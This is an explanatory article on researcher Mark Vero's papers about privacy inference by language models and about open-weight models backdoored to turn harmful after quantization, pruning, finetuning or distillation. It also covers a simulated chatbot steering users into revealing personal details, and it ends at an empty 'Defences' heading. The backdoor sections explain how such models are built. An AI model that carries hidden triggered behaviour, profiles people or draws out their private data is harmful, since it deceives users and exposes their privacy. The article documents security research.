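# Mark Vero: career and research on privacy and language model security

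## Education, doctoral work and collaborators

Mark Vero is a machine learning researcher at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal technical university, who works on the privacy and security of language models. Vero wrote a master's thesis in the university's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) and stayed on as a doctoral student under its head, Martin Vechev. By mid-2026 Vero had written about twenty papers, nearly all with collaborators. Most concern what models can infer about people, how a downloaded model can become harmful after routine processing, or how secure model-written code is.

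A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. One common modification is finetuning, or training the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

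### Studies and present post

The earliest publication under Vero's name is a two-page conference paper from spring 2022 on the automatic design of neural networks, with five co-authors from outside Vechev's group. Vero then moved to privacy research, and in October 2022 released a preprint with Vechev, Mislav Balunović and Dimitar I. Dimitrov, according to the page *Mark Vero* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The preprint is on data leakage in federated learning, a form of training in which participants keep their data and share only model updates.

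The SRI Lab's website lists Vero in a table of past thesis students, with a master's thesis at ETH and the note "PhD student @ SRI", but gives no title or year for the thesis. The table seems to be ordered in alphabetical batches, and Vero is in the same batch as Robin Staab, who finished a master's degree in 2023. Vero probably wrote the thesis around then, which would mean the 2022 preprint predates the doctorate.

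The most recent first-hand evidence of Vero's position is *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a way of testing honeypots, the decoy servers that defenders use to study attackers. Vero's only affiliation on the paper is ETH Zurich. According to the acknowledgements, Vero and Vechev are part of the SRI Lab, and Vero did part of the work as an intern at Google, though no dates are given. Consistent with the internship, five of the nine authors were at Google or Google DeepMind, and the code is in Google Research's public repository. A Swiss government grant funded the work, and Anthropic gave the lab credits for experiments on its models.

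Vero was a member of the lab in May 2026, most probably still as a doctoral student. The acknowledgements confirm the membership but don't include a job title, and the title in the lab's table is undated.

### The lab and the main collaborators

The SRI Lab, a research group in ETH's computer science department, works mainly on reliable and secure machine learning, with an emphasis on language models. Its members also work on mathematical reasoning, AI regulation and quantum computing. Six companies have come out of the lab: DeepCode, ChainSecurity and Invariant Labs, which now have other owners, and LatticeFlow, LogicStar and NetFabric. Some of their founders have written papers with Vero. Veselin Raychev, a co-founder of LogicStar, worked on BaxBench, a benchmark of model-written server software. Pavol Bielik and Petar Tsankov, who co-founded LatticeFlow, worked on a test suite for the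 European Union's AI Act.

Vero's most frequent collaborator apart from Vechev is Robin Staab. Vechev's dblp publication list, *Martin T. Vechev*, includes eleven papers that Staab and Vero co-authored up to December 2025. Among them are the best-known privacy work, on inferring personal facts from ordinary text, and all five attacks that rely on later processing of a model. Staab earned both degrees at ETH, won the Willi Studer Prize for the best master's degree in computer science in 2023, and began a doctorate in Vechev's lab that July. Staab was still at ETH when the pair's latest conference papers came out in 2026.

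Mislav Balunović, a collaborator from the start, wrote five papers with Vero. The first was the federated learning preprint, and later ones covered artificial data tables and the inference of personal facts. Balunović has since finished a doctorate. An SRI Lab staff page lists Balunović as co-founder and chief technology officer of Invariant Labs, which works on the security of AI agents, but the company's own team page lists Luca Beurer-Kellner, another of Vechev's former students, as chief technology officer. Neither page is dated, and the company has changed hands, so both may be out of date.

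Jingxuan He contributed much to Vero's work on code security. Before they worked together, Jingxuan He had published a 2023 paper with Vechev on making code models safer, which won a distinguished paper award at a leading security conference. Jingxuan He and Vero then shared first authorship of a 2024 paper on finetuning models to write secure code, and four more joint papers followed, including BaxBench. An SRI Lab profile page, which has no entries later than 2024, lists Jingxuan He as a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley.

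Kazuki Egashira led three papers with Vero on models that look harmless until a user compresses them. Two concern quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The third, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), concerns pruning, which removes some of the weights. Egashira was at ETH when it appeared in October 2025.

Thibaud Gloaguen, a co-author of the pruning paper, applied the same idea to finetuning with Vero and colleagues. In *Watch your steps* (2026), they built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after a user trains them further. Gloaguen had earlier been a project intern in the lab and still gave an ETH address on the paper.

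Several other first authors were also students or interns. Batuhan Tömekçe, who led a study of what models infer from photographs, was a master's student in the group. Slobodan Jenko, Angéline Pouget, Hanna Yukhymenko and Philipp Guldimann, each the first author of a paper with Vero, are listed among its former interns. Vero's name appears between second and fifth on those five papers. Doctoral students who help supervise a project often appear in these positions, though we can't determine each person's contribution from the order of names.

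### Publications from 2022 to 2026

Vero's author page on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 23 publications up to April 2026. Four works appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper with a new title, which leaves 19. Honeyval and a 2026 paper on watermarking bring the total to 21. The page also lists the paper on finetuning under an old title, "Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs", which Gloaguen and colleagues gave it in May 2025 and had dropped by October.

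Fifteen of the 21 papers were accepted at conferences, 14 of them at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS, the three large peer-reviewed machine learning conferences.

| Year | Conference | Subject | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Computing Frontiers | Automatic design of neural networks | Thorir Mar Ingolfsson |
| 2023 | ICML | Data leakage in federated learning (TabLeak) | Vero |
| 2024 | ICLR | Inferring personal facts from text | Staab |
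| 2024 | ICML | Artificial data tables that users can customize (CuTS) | Vero |
| 2024 | ICML | Finetuning models to write secure code | Jingxuan He and Vero, equally |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Inferring personal facts from images | Tömekçe |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | An artificial dataset for studying such inference | Yukhymenko |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | An attack through quantization | Egashira |
| 2025 | ICLR | Language models as anonymizers of text | Staab |
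| 2025 | ICML | An attack through GGUF, a quantization format | Egashira |
| 2025 | ICML | Attacks on code completion | Jenko |
| 2025 | ICML | Security of model-written server software (BaxBench) | Vero |
| 2026 | ICLR | An attack through finetuning | Gloaguen |
| 2026 | ICLR | An attack through pruning | Egashira |
| 2026 | ICML | Automatic construction of code security tests (AutoBaxBuilder) | Tobias von Arx |

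The other six are preprints: Honeyval; the watermarking paper; and papers on fair representation learning (2024); the AI Act test suite (2024); hidden behaviours that survive distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs (October 2025); and secure code from reasoning models (April 2026).

In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the head of the group is usually listed last. Judging by author order, the projects most clearly Vero's own are TabLeak, CuTS, BaxBench, Honeyval and the paper on secure code, where Vero shares first authorship. They move from the leakage of private data to software security. The papers on attacks through downloaded models, which make up much of the work from 2024 and 2025, all have other first authors.

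The known awards went to papers rather than to Vero personally. The 2024 ICLR paper on inference from text was a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers, and also won a 2024 Privacy Papers for Policymakers (PPPM) award. The first quantization attack was selected for a talk at a safety workshop during ICML 2024. Two of the lab's eight papers at ICLR 2026 were oral presentations, which are rarer than spotlights. The lab's announcement does not name them, but an apparently unofficial website lists the finetuning attack by Gloaguen and colleagues among that year's talks. *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, the pruning attack, was a poster, according to its page on the conference website.

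Vero's views on AI risk appear in these joint papers and are shared by all the co-authors. Honeyval, for instance, forecasts that autonomous cyberattacks by coding agents will keep increasing. It has nine authors, most of whom work outside ETH.

### Papers outside the main lines

Four papers fit none of the three subjects. The 2022 conference paper is about neural architecture search, in which a program looks through possible network designs for a good one. Training every candidate to measure its performance would take far too much computation, so Ingolfsson, Vero and their co-authors worked on shrinking the set of candidates beforehand. They used statistics that require no training and grouped designs by their computational graphs, which show which operations feed into which.

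Pouget, Nikola Jovanović, Vero, Staab and Vechev wrote the 2024 preprint on fair representation learning. Researchers in this field convert data about people into a form that remains useful for prediction but reveals little about a sensitive trait such as sex or ethnicity. A model trained on the converted data should be less able to discriminate, even if its developer makes no effort to make it fair.

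COMPL-AI, also from 2024, is Vero's paper closest to regulation. The SRI Lab lists him fifth of twelve authors. According to its full title, the paper offers a "technical interpretation" of the EU AI Act and a set of benchmarks. The Act requires certain AI systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but a developer cannot test a model for robustness until someone has decided what to measure. That decision is debatable, so a good score on such benchmarks cannot by itself establish that a model complies with the law.

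The 2026 paper concerns watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in model-generated text so that a detector can recognise it later. The simplest watermarks show only whether a given model wrote the text. A multibit watermark also carries a message, such as a user's identity or the time of writing. Vero and his co-authors encode every bit of the message at every token (a word or part of one). As the text grows, the encoder tracks which bits are still too weakly encoded and gives them more weight.

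They compared the method with eight others on messages of up to 64 bits. It recovered messages more accurately and withstood changes to the text better, and its lead grew with longer messages and with watermarks that disturb the text less. They also objected to how earlier work had measured success. If each bit of a 64-bit message were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole message would be right only about 53% of the time, and a single wrong bit can point to the wrong user. They therefore proposed a confidence score for each bit, which shows anyone reading the watermark which parts of the message to trust.

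## Experiments on what models and training updates reveal about people

Vero's privacy research began with tables of personal records and later moved to ordinary text and photographs. In each case, the experiments measure how much an outsider can work out from seemingly harmless material that someone shares. Most of the scores below date from 2022 to 2024 and are for models that have long since been superseded.

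### Recovering records from training updates

Hospitals and banks often cannot pool their records, but federated learning lets them train a model together without doing so. A central server sends each participant the current model, and the participant uses its own records to compute how the weights should change. The participant sends back only this update, the gradient.

The gradient depends on the records, however, so a curious server operator can try to reconstruct them from it. The operator starts with made-up records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient resembles the one the server received. Other researchers had already done this with images and text. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first comprehensive attack of this kind on tabular data.

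Tables are hard to reconstruct because they mix categories, such as occupation, with numbers, such as age. The matching procedure makes small adjustments, but no small adjustment turns "nurse" into "teacher". TabLeak therefore gives every possible category a probability, adjusts the probabilities gradually, and picks the most likely category at the end. Mixing categories and numbers also makes the search unstable, so different starting points lead to different answers. To handle this, the attack runs many searches, lines up the rows that seem to correspond, and takes the median for each cell.

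The attacker can also use the repeated searches to tell which cells of a reconstructed table to trust without seeing the real data, because a cell on which the searches agree is usually correct. This helps because a wrong table row looks as plausible as a right one, whereas a badly reconstructed photograph is visibly noise.

The table below gives the share of cells that TabLeak recovered from Adult, a standard census dataset. The last column is the score of a guesser who ignores the update but knows how common each value is.

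| Rows behind the update | TabLeak | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% |

At 32 rows, the better of two earlier attacks reached 66.6%. At 128 rows, TabLeak was on average only ten points better than guessing, but more than 93% correct on the quarter of cells where the searches agreed most. Categories were easier to recover than numbers, by up to 30 points. This increases the privacy risk because sensitive facts such as medical test results are often categories.

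These figures are for a small network at the very start of training and an attacker who already knows the column the model is learning to predict. When the attacker had to estimate that column, the 32-row score fell slightly, to 76.9%. Training lowered it more, to 64.5% by the fifteenth pass through the data, though a server can attack early. The attack failed entirely on a linear model, the simplest one tested.

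Adding random noise to the updates also helped. With batches of 32 rows, a moderate amount brought the attack down to the level of guessing and lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Smaller batches needed more noise, and this kind of noise gives no formal privacy guarantee.

Vero and colleagues also estimated that an attack on a system covering every US bank customer would expose at least 65 million people, a quarter of all adults. The experiment doesn't support that number, because its figure of a quarter refers to cells in a table, not people.

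Institutions can publish an artificial table with the same statistical patterns as the real one instead of training a model together. *CuTS* (Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2023) lets the data owner specify requirements for the artificial table. The owner might exclude records of people under 25 with doctorates, require equal average ages for men and women, or hide which illnesses are most common among a drug company's trial patients.

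CuTS first trains a generator to reproduce how often combinations of values occur in the real table. It then turns each requirement into a numerical penalty and trains the generator further to minimize the mismatch with the real table plus the weighted sum of the penalties. It also discards any generated row that breaks a rule every row must obey.

Users can require differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. CuTS meets this requirement by adding noise during the first stage and not using the real records in the second. The other requirements apply to the table as a whole and guarantee nothing about individuals.

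In one test, the owner wanted a version of Adult from which nobody could learn to predict sex. A standard classifier trained on the artificial table predicted sex with 50.2% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, compared with 83.3% without the requirement. A classifier trained on the same table to predict income still reached 84.4% accuracy, about a point below one trained on the real data. Making income predictions nearly independent of sex lowered accuracy more, from 85.4% to 82.1%, but the result was still better than those of the two specialized methods in the comparison.

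CuTS has to sort every number into one of 32 ranges, and it cannot express rules that relate one row to another.

### Inferring personal facts from text

Most earlier research on privacy and language models concerned memorization, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. That risk is limited to people whose details were in the data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied attribute inference, in which a model deduces a fact from text it is given, even if it has never seen that text before. This risk extends to anyone who writes online.

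One of their examples is an invented comment, modelled on real ones, about a bad intersection where the writer is always "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't name a place, but the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had enough general knowledge to make the connection. The writer also says the intersection is on their commute, which suggests that they live there. A few such facts can be enough to identify someone. Earlier research had found that location, gender and date of birth together single out about half of the US population.

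To measure the ability on real text, they used 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of them spent a week labelling eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each label, they recorded how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. The labellers could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The models got only the comments and their dates.

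The main test compared guesses by nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% on location, which it had to name freely rather than choose from a list. Larger models did better than smaller ones. For example, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%.

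This is a practical threat because GPT-4 does quickly and cheaply what a patient investigator could always have done. It processed all the profiles in about 27.5 minutes for roughly $20, while the human labelling took 112 hours, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because eight requests ran in parallel and the people also had to grade their own labels, but that matters little when the gap is about 240-fold in time and 100-fold in cost.

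Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation to get the user to reveal personal information. It correctly guessed location, age or sex 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user, so the experiment shows that such a chatbot is feasible but did not test how real people would respond to it.

### How far to trust the scores

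The 85.5% accuracy figure is how often GPT-4 agreed with the labellers, as nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. As a check, Staab and colleagues had about a quarter of the dataset labelled twice, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, so some of its apparent errors probably came from doubtful labels. However, agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, because two people and a model can share the same stereotype and all be wrong.

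A second problem is selection. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, but the main test scored only the quarter or so for which a human reader had found a clue. The comments also came from 381 forums chosen as likely to contain personal details. The score therefore measures how well a model reads clues that are present, not how much it could learn about a typical user or how often it would make a confident but wrong guess about someone who had revealed nothing.

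The third doubt is that a model might recognise the text instead of reasoning about it, because Reddit comments from before 2016 were probably in many models' training data. To test this, the researchers gave the models the first part of each of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the originals. Almost all the close matches were web addresses, well-known jokes and similar material. They could not run the test on Anthropic's models, and it would not detect vaguer kinds of memory.

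Outside researchers could not check any of this on the same data, because publishing the labelled profiles would have exposed the people in them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional people, each with eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then played these people in simulated discussion threads, instructed to write in character without stating their attributes outright. This produced 7,823 comments, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

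In a test, 40 people could barely tell the comments from real ones. They were right 51.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

SynthPAI helps with two of the doubts. Its fictional people have known attributes, so human labels can be checked against them. The labels were correct 83% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often such labels are wrong. The comments were also new, so the 18 models tested could not have memorized them, and GPT-4 still scored 76%. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real profiles, but the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or location outright. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain most of GPT-4's accuracy on the real profiles.

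GPT-4 created the fictional people and helped label the comments, which may have made its own task easier. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, performed almost as well.

### From text to photographs

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with photographs from Reddit. They looked for pictures of rooms and belongings rather than people, since software for recognising traits from faces and bodies already existed. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall points to Wisconsin. They labelled each image without looking at the rest of the poster's profile, then dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted, which makes these labels somewhat more reliable than the ones for text.

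GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, got 77.6% of the 554 labels right, and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. The best open-weight model reached 66.4%, so stricter safeguards on commercial models would not remove the risk. GPT-4V refused more than half of the questions when they were asked plainly, but the refusals were easy to get around. It processed the whole set in five minutes for $12, while human labelling took about 40 hours.

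The headline score counts a place as correct if the country is right, even when the label names a city or state. GPT-4V scored 87.0% on place of residence by that rule, but only 58.4% when its answer had to match the label's full detail. Letting the model zoom in on parts of the picture, such as a letter on a wall, raised the stricter score by about 6.5 points. The dataset is also small and, like the Reddit profiles, unpublished.

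*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a set of several thousand labelled photos for testing what a model can infer from many pictures of one person's life. The paper's system combines evidence within and across images. The traits it tries to infer include health and psychological traits, which Tömekçe and colleagues had largely left out on ethical grounds.

### Rewriting text until inference fails

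Ordinary anonymization tools find and blank out items such as names, places and dates. They do little about indirect clues to location, such as a mention of hook turns. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that was supposed to remove every location, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes it covered, the tool cut accuracy by 41 points on the easiest labels and by less than 8 on the hardest.

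Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used the attack as a defence. One model reads the text and guesses the author's attributes, giving reasons. A second model uses the guesses to remove the passages that revealed those attributes or make them vaguer. The two steps repeat on the new version until the first model can no longer infer anything, or for a fixed number of rounds.

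They tested this on 426 of the real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker:

| Version of the text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After the Azure tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

A model that rewrote the text without the guesses did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two. After three rounds of the full method, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after the Azure tool was used. Countries were harder to hide, and GPT-4 still got 46.1% of them right.

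The rewritten text was also more useful. Fifty people compared samples from both methods, based on invented conversations instead of the real profiles. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten versions 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning. The Azure versions, full of asterisks, got 0.38 and 0.47. More rounds of rewriting increased privacy but reduced how much meaning was preserved, from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

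An attacker who is right about 42% of the time still learns a good deal. Some of the remaining correct guesses rely on stereotypes. If someone writes about lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman, and no rewriting can prevent that without changing the subject. GPT-4 rated its correct guesses on the rewritten text as relying less often on direct evidence.

The more serious limit is that the test used GPT-4 as the attacker. Staab and colleagues say the method gives no guarantee against a stronger model, or against someone who knows more about the author. They expect defences to improve along with attacks, since better models also rewrite better, but this does not help text already online, which stays the same while attackers improve.

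Someone who uses a commercial model to anonymize a comment must send the original to the company that runs the model. An open-weight model running on the user's own machine avoids this, and one such model, Llama 3.1, did nearly as well as GPT-4.

### Later tests with agents and users

By 2026 researchers were testing agents that search the web on their own. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference and gave an agent only each person's name and affiliation. The agent searched, read pages and images, updated its notes and chose new searches.

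With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15 facts each, all correct, in 18 minutes. Gemini took slightly longer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o took about five minutes and found 70 facts with similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 a person.

The results depended almost entirely on web search. GPT-4o produced no correct facts about these people without web access. With an ordinary search function and extra reasoning, but no special agent, 92% of its facts were correct, though it found only nine per person. This supports the central claim of *Beyond Memorization*, that the danger comes mostly from what a model can do with the text it is given.

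The scores are not comparable because the 2023 test involved deducing hidden attributes from anonymous comments, while the agent started with a name and gathered public information, including facts stated outright. Researchers also leave an unusually full public record, which is partly why they were chosen for the study. Even at 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones, and with GPT-4.1 the number was about 20.

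Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably better at this, because the ability has risen with general capability in all of these studies. Most of the commercial models with web search refused none of the requests, but Gemini's research agent refused all of them.

People are poor at seeing the risk in advance. In mid-2025, Wang, Taft and colleagues showed 240 US adults short SynthPAI texts and asked which attributes a model could infer (*Beyond PII*, 2025). Their answers were only a little better than chance, even though more than three-quarters of them used chatbots at least a few times a week. Nearly half were concerned once they learned what a model could infer.

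Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute to hide and asked them to rewrite the text. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. This success rate beat that of Rescriber, a dedicated privacy tool, but not that of ChatGPT, which had the same information. People writing online would probably do worse, since they get no such hint. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective, presumably because a clue like the hook turn is still there after the wording changes. Replacing details with something more general worked better, as did making the text ambiguous.

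## Demonstrations that a downloaded model can turn harmful later

Running an open-weight model locally keeps a user's text private, but the user has to trust the downloaded file. Vero has co-written six papers on how an attacker could abuse that trust.

Five of the six papers assume the same sequence of events. An attacker publishes a model that behaves well in safety tests and scores well on benchmarks. A user downloads it and processes it in some routine way, such as compressing it to fit on a laptop. The processing activates dormant behaviour, meaning harmful behaviour that the attacker built into the model to stay hidden until a later event. The attacker does not have to do anything after publishing the model. The sixth paper, on distillation, studies a different kind of attack.

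Researchers built all the altered models in these experiments and also played the part of the unsuspecting user. The results show that the attacks are feasible but don't measure how often anyone carries them out, so a success rate of 90% is not the chance that a downloaded model is compromised.

### Quantization

A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for many home computers. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes.

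Rounding discards information. If the permitted values are 0.5 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5, including 0.30 and 0.44. Two models can therefore differ at full precision and be identical after rounding. An attacker can change a single weight only slightly without changing its rounded value, but a model has billions of weights.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) were the first to use the rounding in quantization to attack language models, building on earlier work with small image classifiers. They trained a model to misbehave and calculated the range of values for each weight that would round to the same result. Then they trained the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The resulting model behaves well, but quantizing it produces exactly the same harmful model as quantizing the original one.

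They targeted three simple quantization methods at once (LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4) and tried three kinds of harm. One altered model wrote insecure code, another refused harmless requests with plausible excuses, and a third worked the word "McDonald's" into its answers, as a stand-in for covert advertising. The last column of the table below gives the range across the three methods.

| Measure | Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
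|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5–26.6% |
| | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| | StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7–19.3% |
| | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Refusals | Phi-2 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 23.4–29.3% |
| | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| "McDonald's" | Phi-2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 35.7–45.3% |
| | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |

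Three of the four altered coding models wrote safer code than the originals until someone quantized them, and that safer code could attract users who care about security. The test covered only the four types of Python vulnerability that the training had targeted, so it does not measure the security of the models' code in general.

Safety training by the original developer did not prevent the attack. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with such training, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before quantization and up to 72.3% afterwards. Phi-2 was an easier target than StarCoder-1b because it has more large weights, which make its rounding ranges almost twice as wide and give the attacker more room to change the weights. Developers might therefore make models harder to attack by keeping the weights small during training.

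Many people use more elaborate quantization methods, which lose less accuracy. Some of the most popular are those in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and ollama, two programs for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's most common methods search for the best scale for each small group of weights. Changing one weight can change how the others in its group are rounded, so an attacker cannot calculate exact safe ranges.

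In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that ranges estimated from the rounding errors were good enough to make a single altered copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B misbehave in nine GGUF formats. Its rate of secure code fell from 100% to between 11% and 44%, depending on the format. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.9% to between 24% and 86%, and refusals from 1.6% to between 21% and 32%. The gaps in the paper's abstract (88.7, 85.0 and 30.1 points) are for the format in which each attack worked best.

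They also altered four small safety-trained models. The altered models answered at most 15% of harmful requests at full precision, but 75% to 94% after 4-bit quantization.

Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and upload the compressed versions for others, so a volunteer can unknowingly activate the harmful behaviour and distribute the result. At the time of the paper, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, had more than 70,000 GGUF models.

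The GGUF attack carried over only partly to other advanced methods. Against one called GPTQ, it cut the share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6% but produced hardly any advertising. In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) instead planted outliers among the model's weights. If one weight in a group is far larger than the rest, the permitted values have to spread out to reach it, and the smaller weights may all round to zero. An attacker can therefore choose which weights become zero. The attack works on GPTQ, AWQ and the more advanced GGUF formats known as I-quants. Zhan and colleagues say that earlier attacks consistently failed on methods like these, which slightly overstates the case, given the GPTQ result for code.

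This paper dates from May 2026, too late for the CSAuthors list, and was Vero's 22nd. It also appeared at ICML.

### Pruning

Pruning usually removes the weights that contribute least to a model's output. Common methods select largely the same weights, so an attacker can predict which ones they will remove. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira and colleagues put the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep, and a correction into weights it would probably remove. The correction cancels out the harmful behaviour until a user prunes the model. In most tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the correcting weights.

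They tested five models of about 7 to 9 billion weights with the three pruning methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Before pruning, altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered between 2% and 9% of harmful requests, much like the originals. After one of the methods, Wanda, removed half their weights, they answered between 81% and 93%. Versions altered to refuse requests did so at least 96% of the time after pruning, and versions altered to mention McDonald's did so at least as often.

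The attack was less reliable with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. In the weakest case, an altered Llama answered 19.3% of harmful requests after pruning, compared with 18.7% for an ordinary Llama pruned the same way. The paper's claim that altered models "consistently" misbehave after any of the three methods is therefore too strong.

Quantizing a pruned model as well made little difference to the harmful behaviour.

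### Finetuning

Finetuning is harder to exploit because the attacker does not know what data the user will choose. While building the model, Gloaguen and colleagues repeatedly simulated a short round of finetuning on general-purpose data and adjusted the starting weights so that the harmful behaviour would appear afterwards. They also trained the model to misbehave when random noise disturbed its weights, which helped the attack work with other data and settings. Another training objective kept the published model close to a harmless one.

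The table shows how often the behaviour appeared before finetuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four public datasets. Here "compliance" means answering harmful requests.

| Behaviour | Model | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| | Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
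| Compliance | Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Refusals | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| | Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

The attack was much better at removing safeguards than at adding new behaviors, partly because finetuning weakens safety training even in a model that hasn't been tampered with. The unaltered Llama 3.2 3B answered 4.4% of harmful requests before finetuning and between 11% and 43% afterwards. Advertising and refusals hardly appeared after training on general instructions, since that data teaches a model to give normal, helpful answers.

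The advertising attack on Llama 3.2 1B varied widely with the user's finetuning settings, although Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack strongly robust to them. With their standard settings and the medical data, an average of 43.6% of answers contained the advertisement. This fell to 0.6% when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was doubled, and to 4.8% when it was cut to a fifth. Finetuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, gave 8.8%. Longer training weakened the attack less, with 31.1% of answers still containing the advertisement after five times as many steps.

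The attack is still a practical concern, because the standard settings are close to the defaults of a Hugging Face library, and an attacker with a popular model needs only some users to activate the attack. An altered model can also attract users with its abilities. One was better at Galician than the model it came from, and after it was finetuned on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

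These experiments used models of at most three billion weights because simulating finetuning takes a lot of computing power. The original quantization study also left out the largest open-weight models, so these papers do not show that the attacks work equally well on them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that the student can also inherit a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Unlike quantization or pruning, distillation does not activate the behaviour, so someone still has to enter the trigger.

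They first distilled six backdoored teacher models from earlier research into student models. Given the trigger, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but none of the students answered more than 6%. The triggers were rare words or phrases that hardly ever occurred in the distillation data, so the students had almost no chance to learn the backdoors.

De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. A single trigger word shifts those probabilities slightly towards the harmful behaviour, even when the teacher's visible answer is normal. Over many examples, the student learns to associate the trigger words with the harmful behaviour.

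This worked, though unevenly. A Llama student answered 24% of harmful requests containing the trigger in one setup and 60% in another, where the attacker had prepared for several possible datasets. A Qwen student answered 63% with the trigger but also 45% without it, so an ordinary safety test would have exposed the problem. When a Llama 2 teacher trained a Mistral student, the trigger made no difference. A harmless test behaviour, answering in French, transferred much more cleanly. In three pairs of models, students answered in French 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% without it.

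The attacker has to guess what data the user will choose, but a rough guess is often enough because common English words occur in most datasets. The paper did not test any defences.

### Defences

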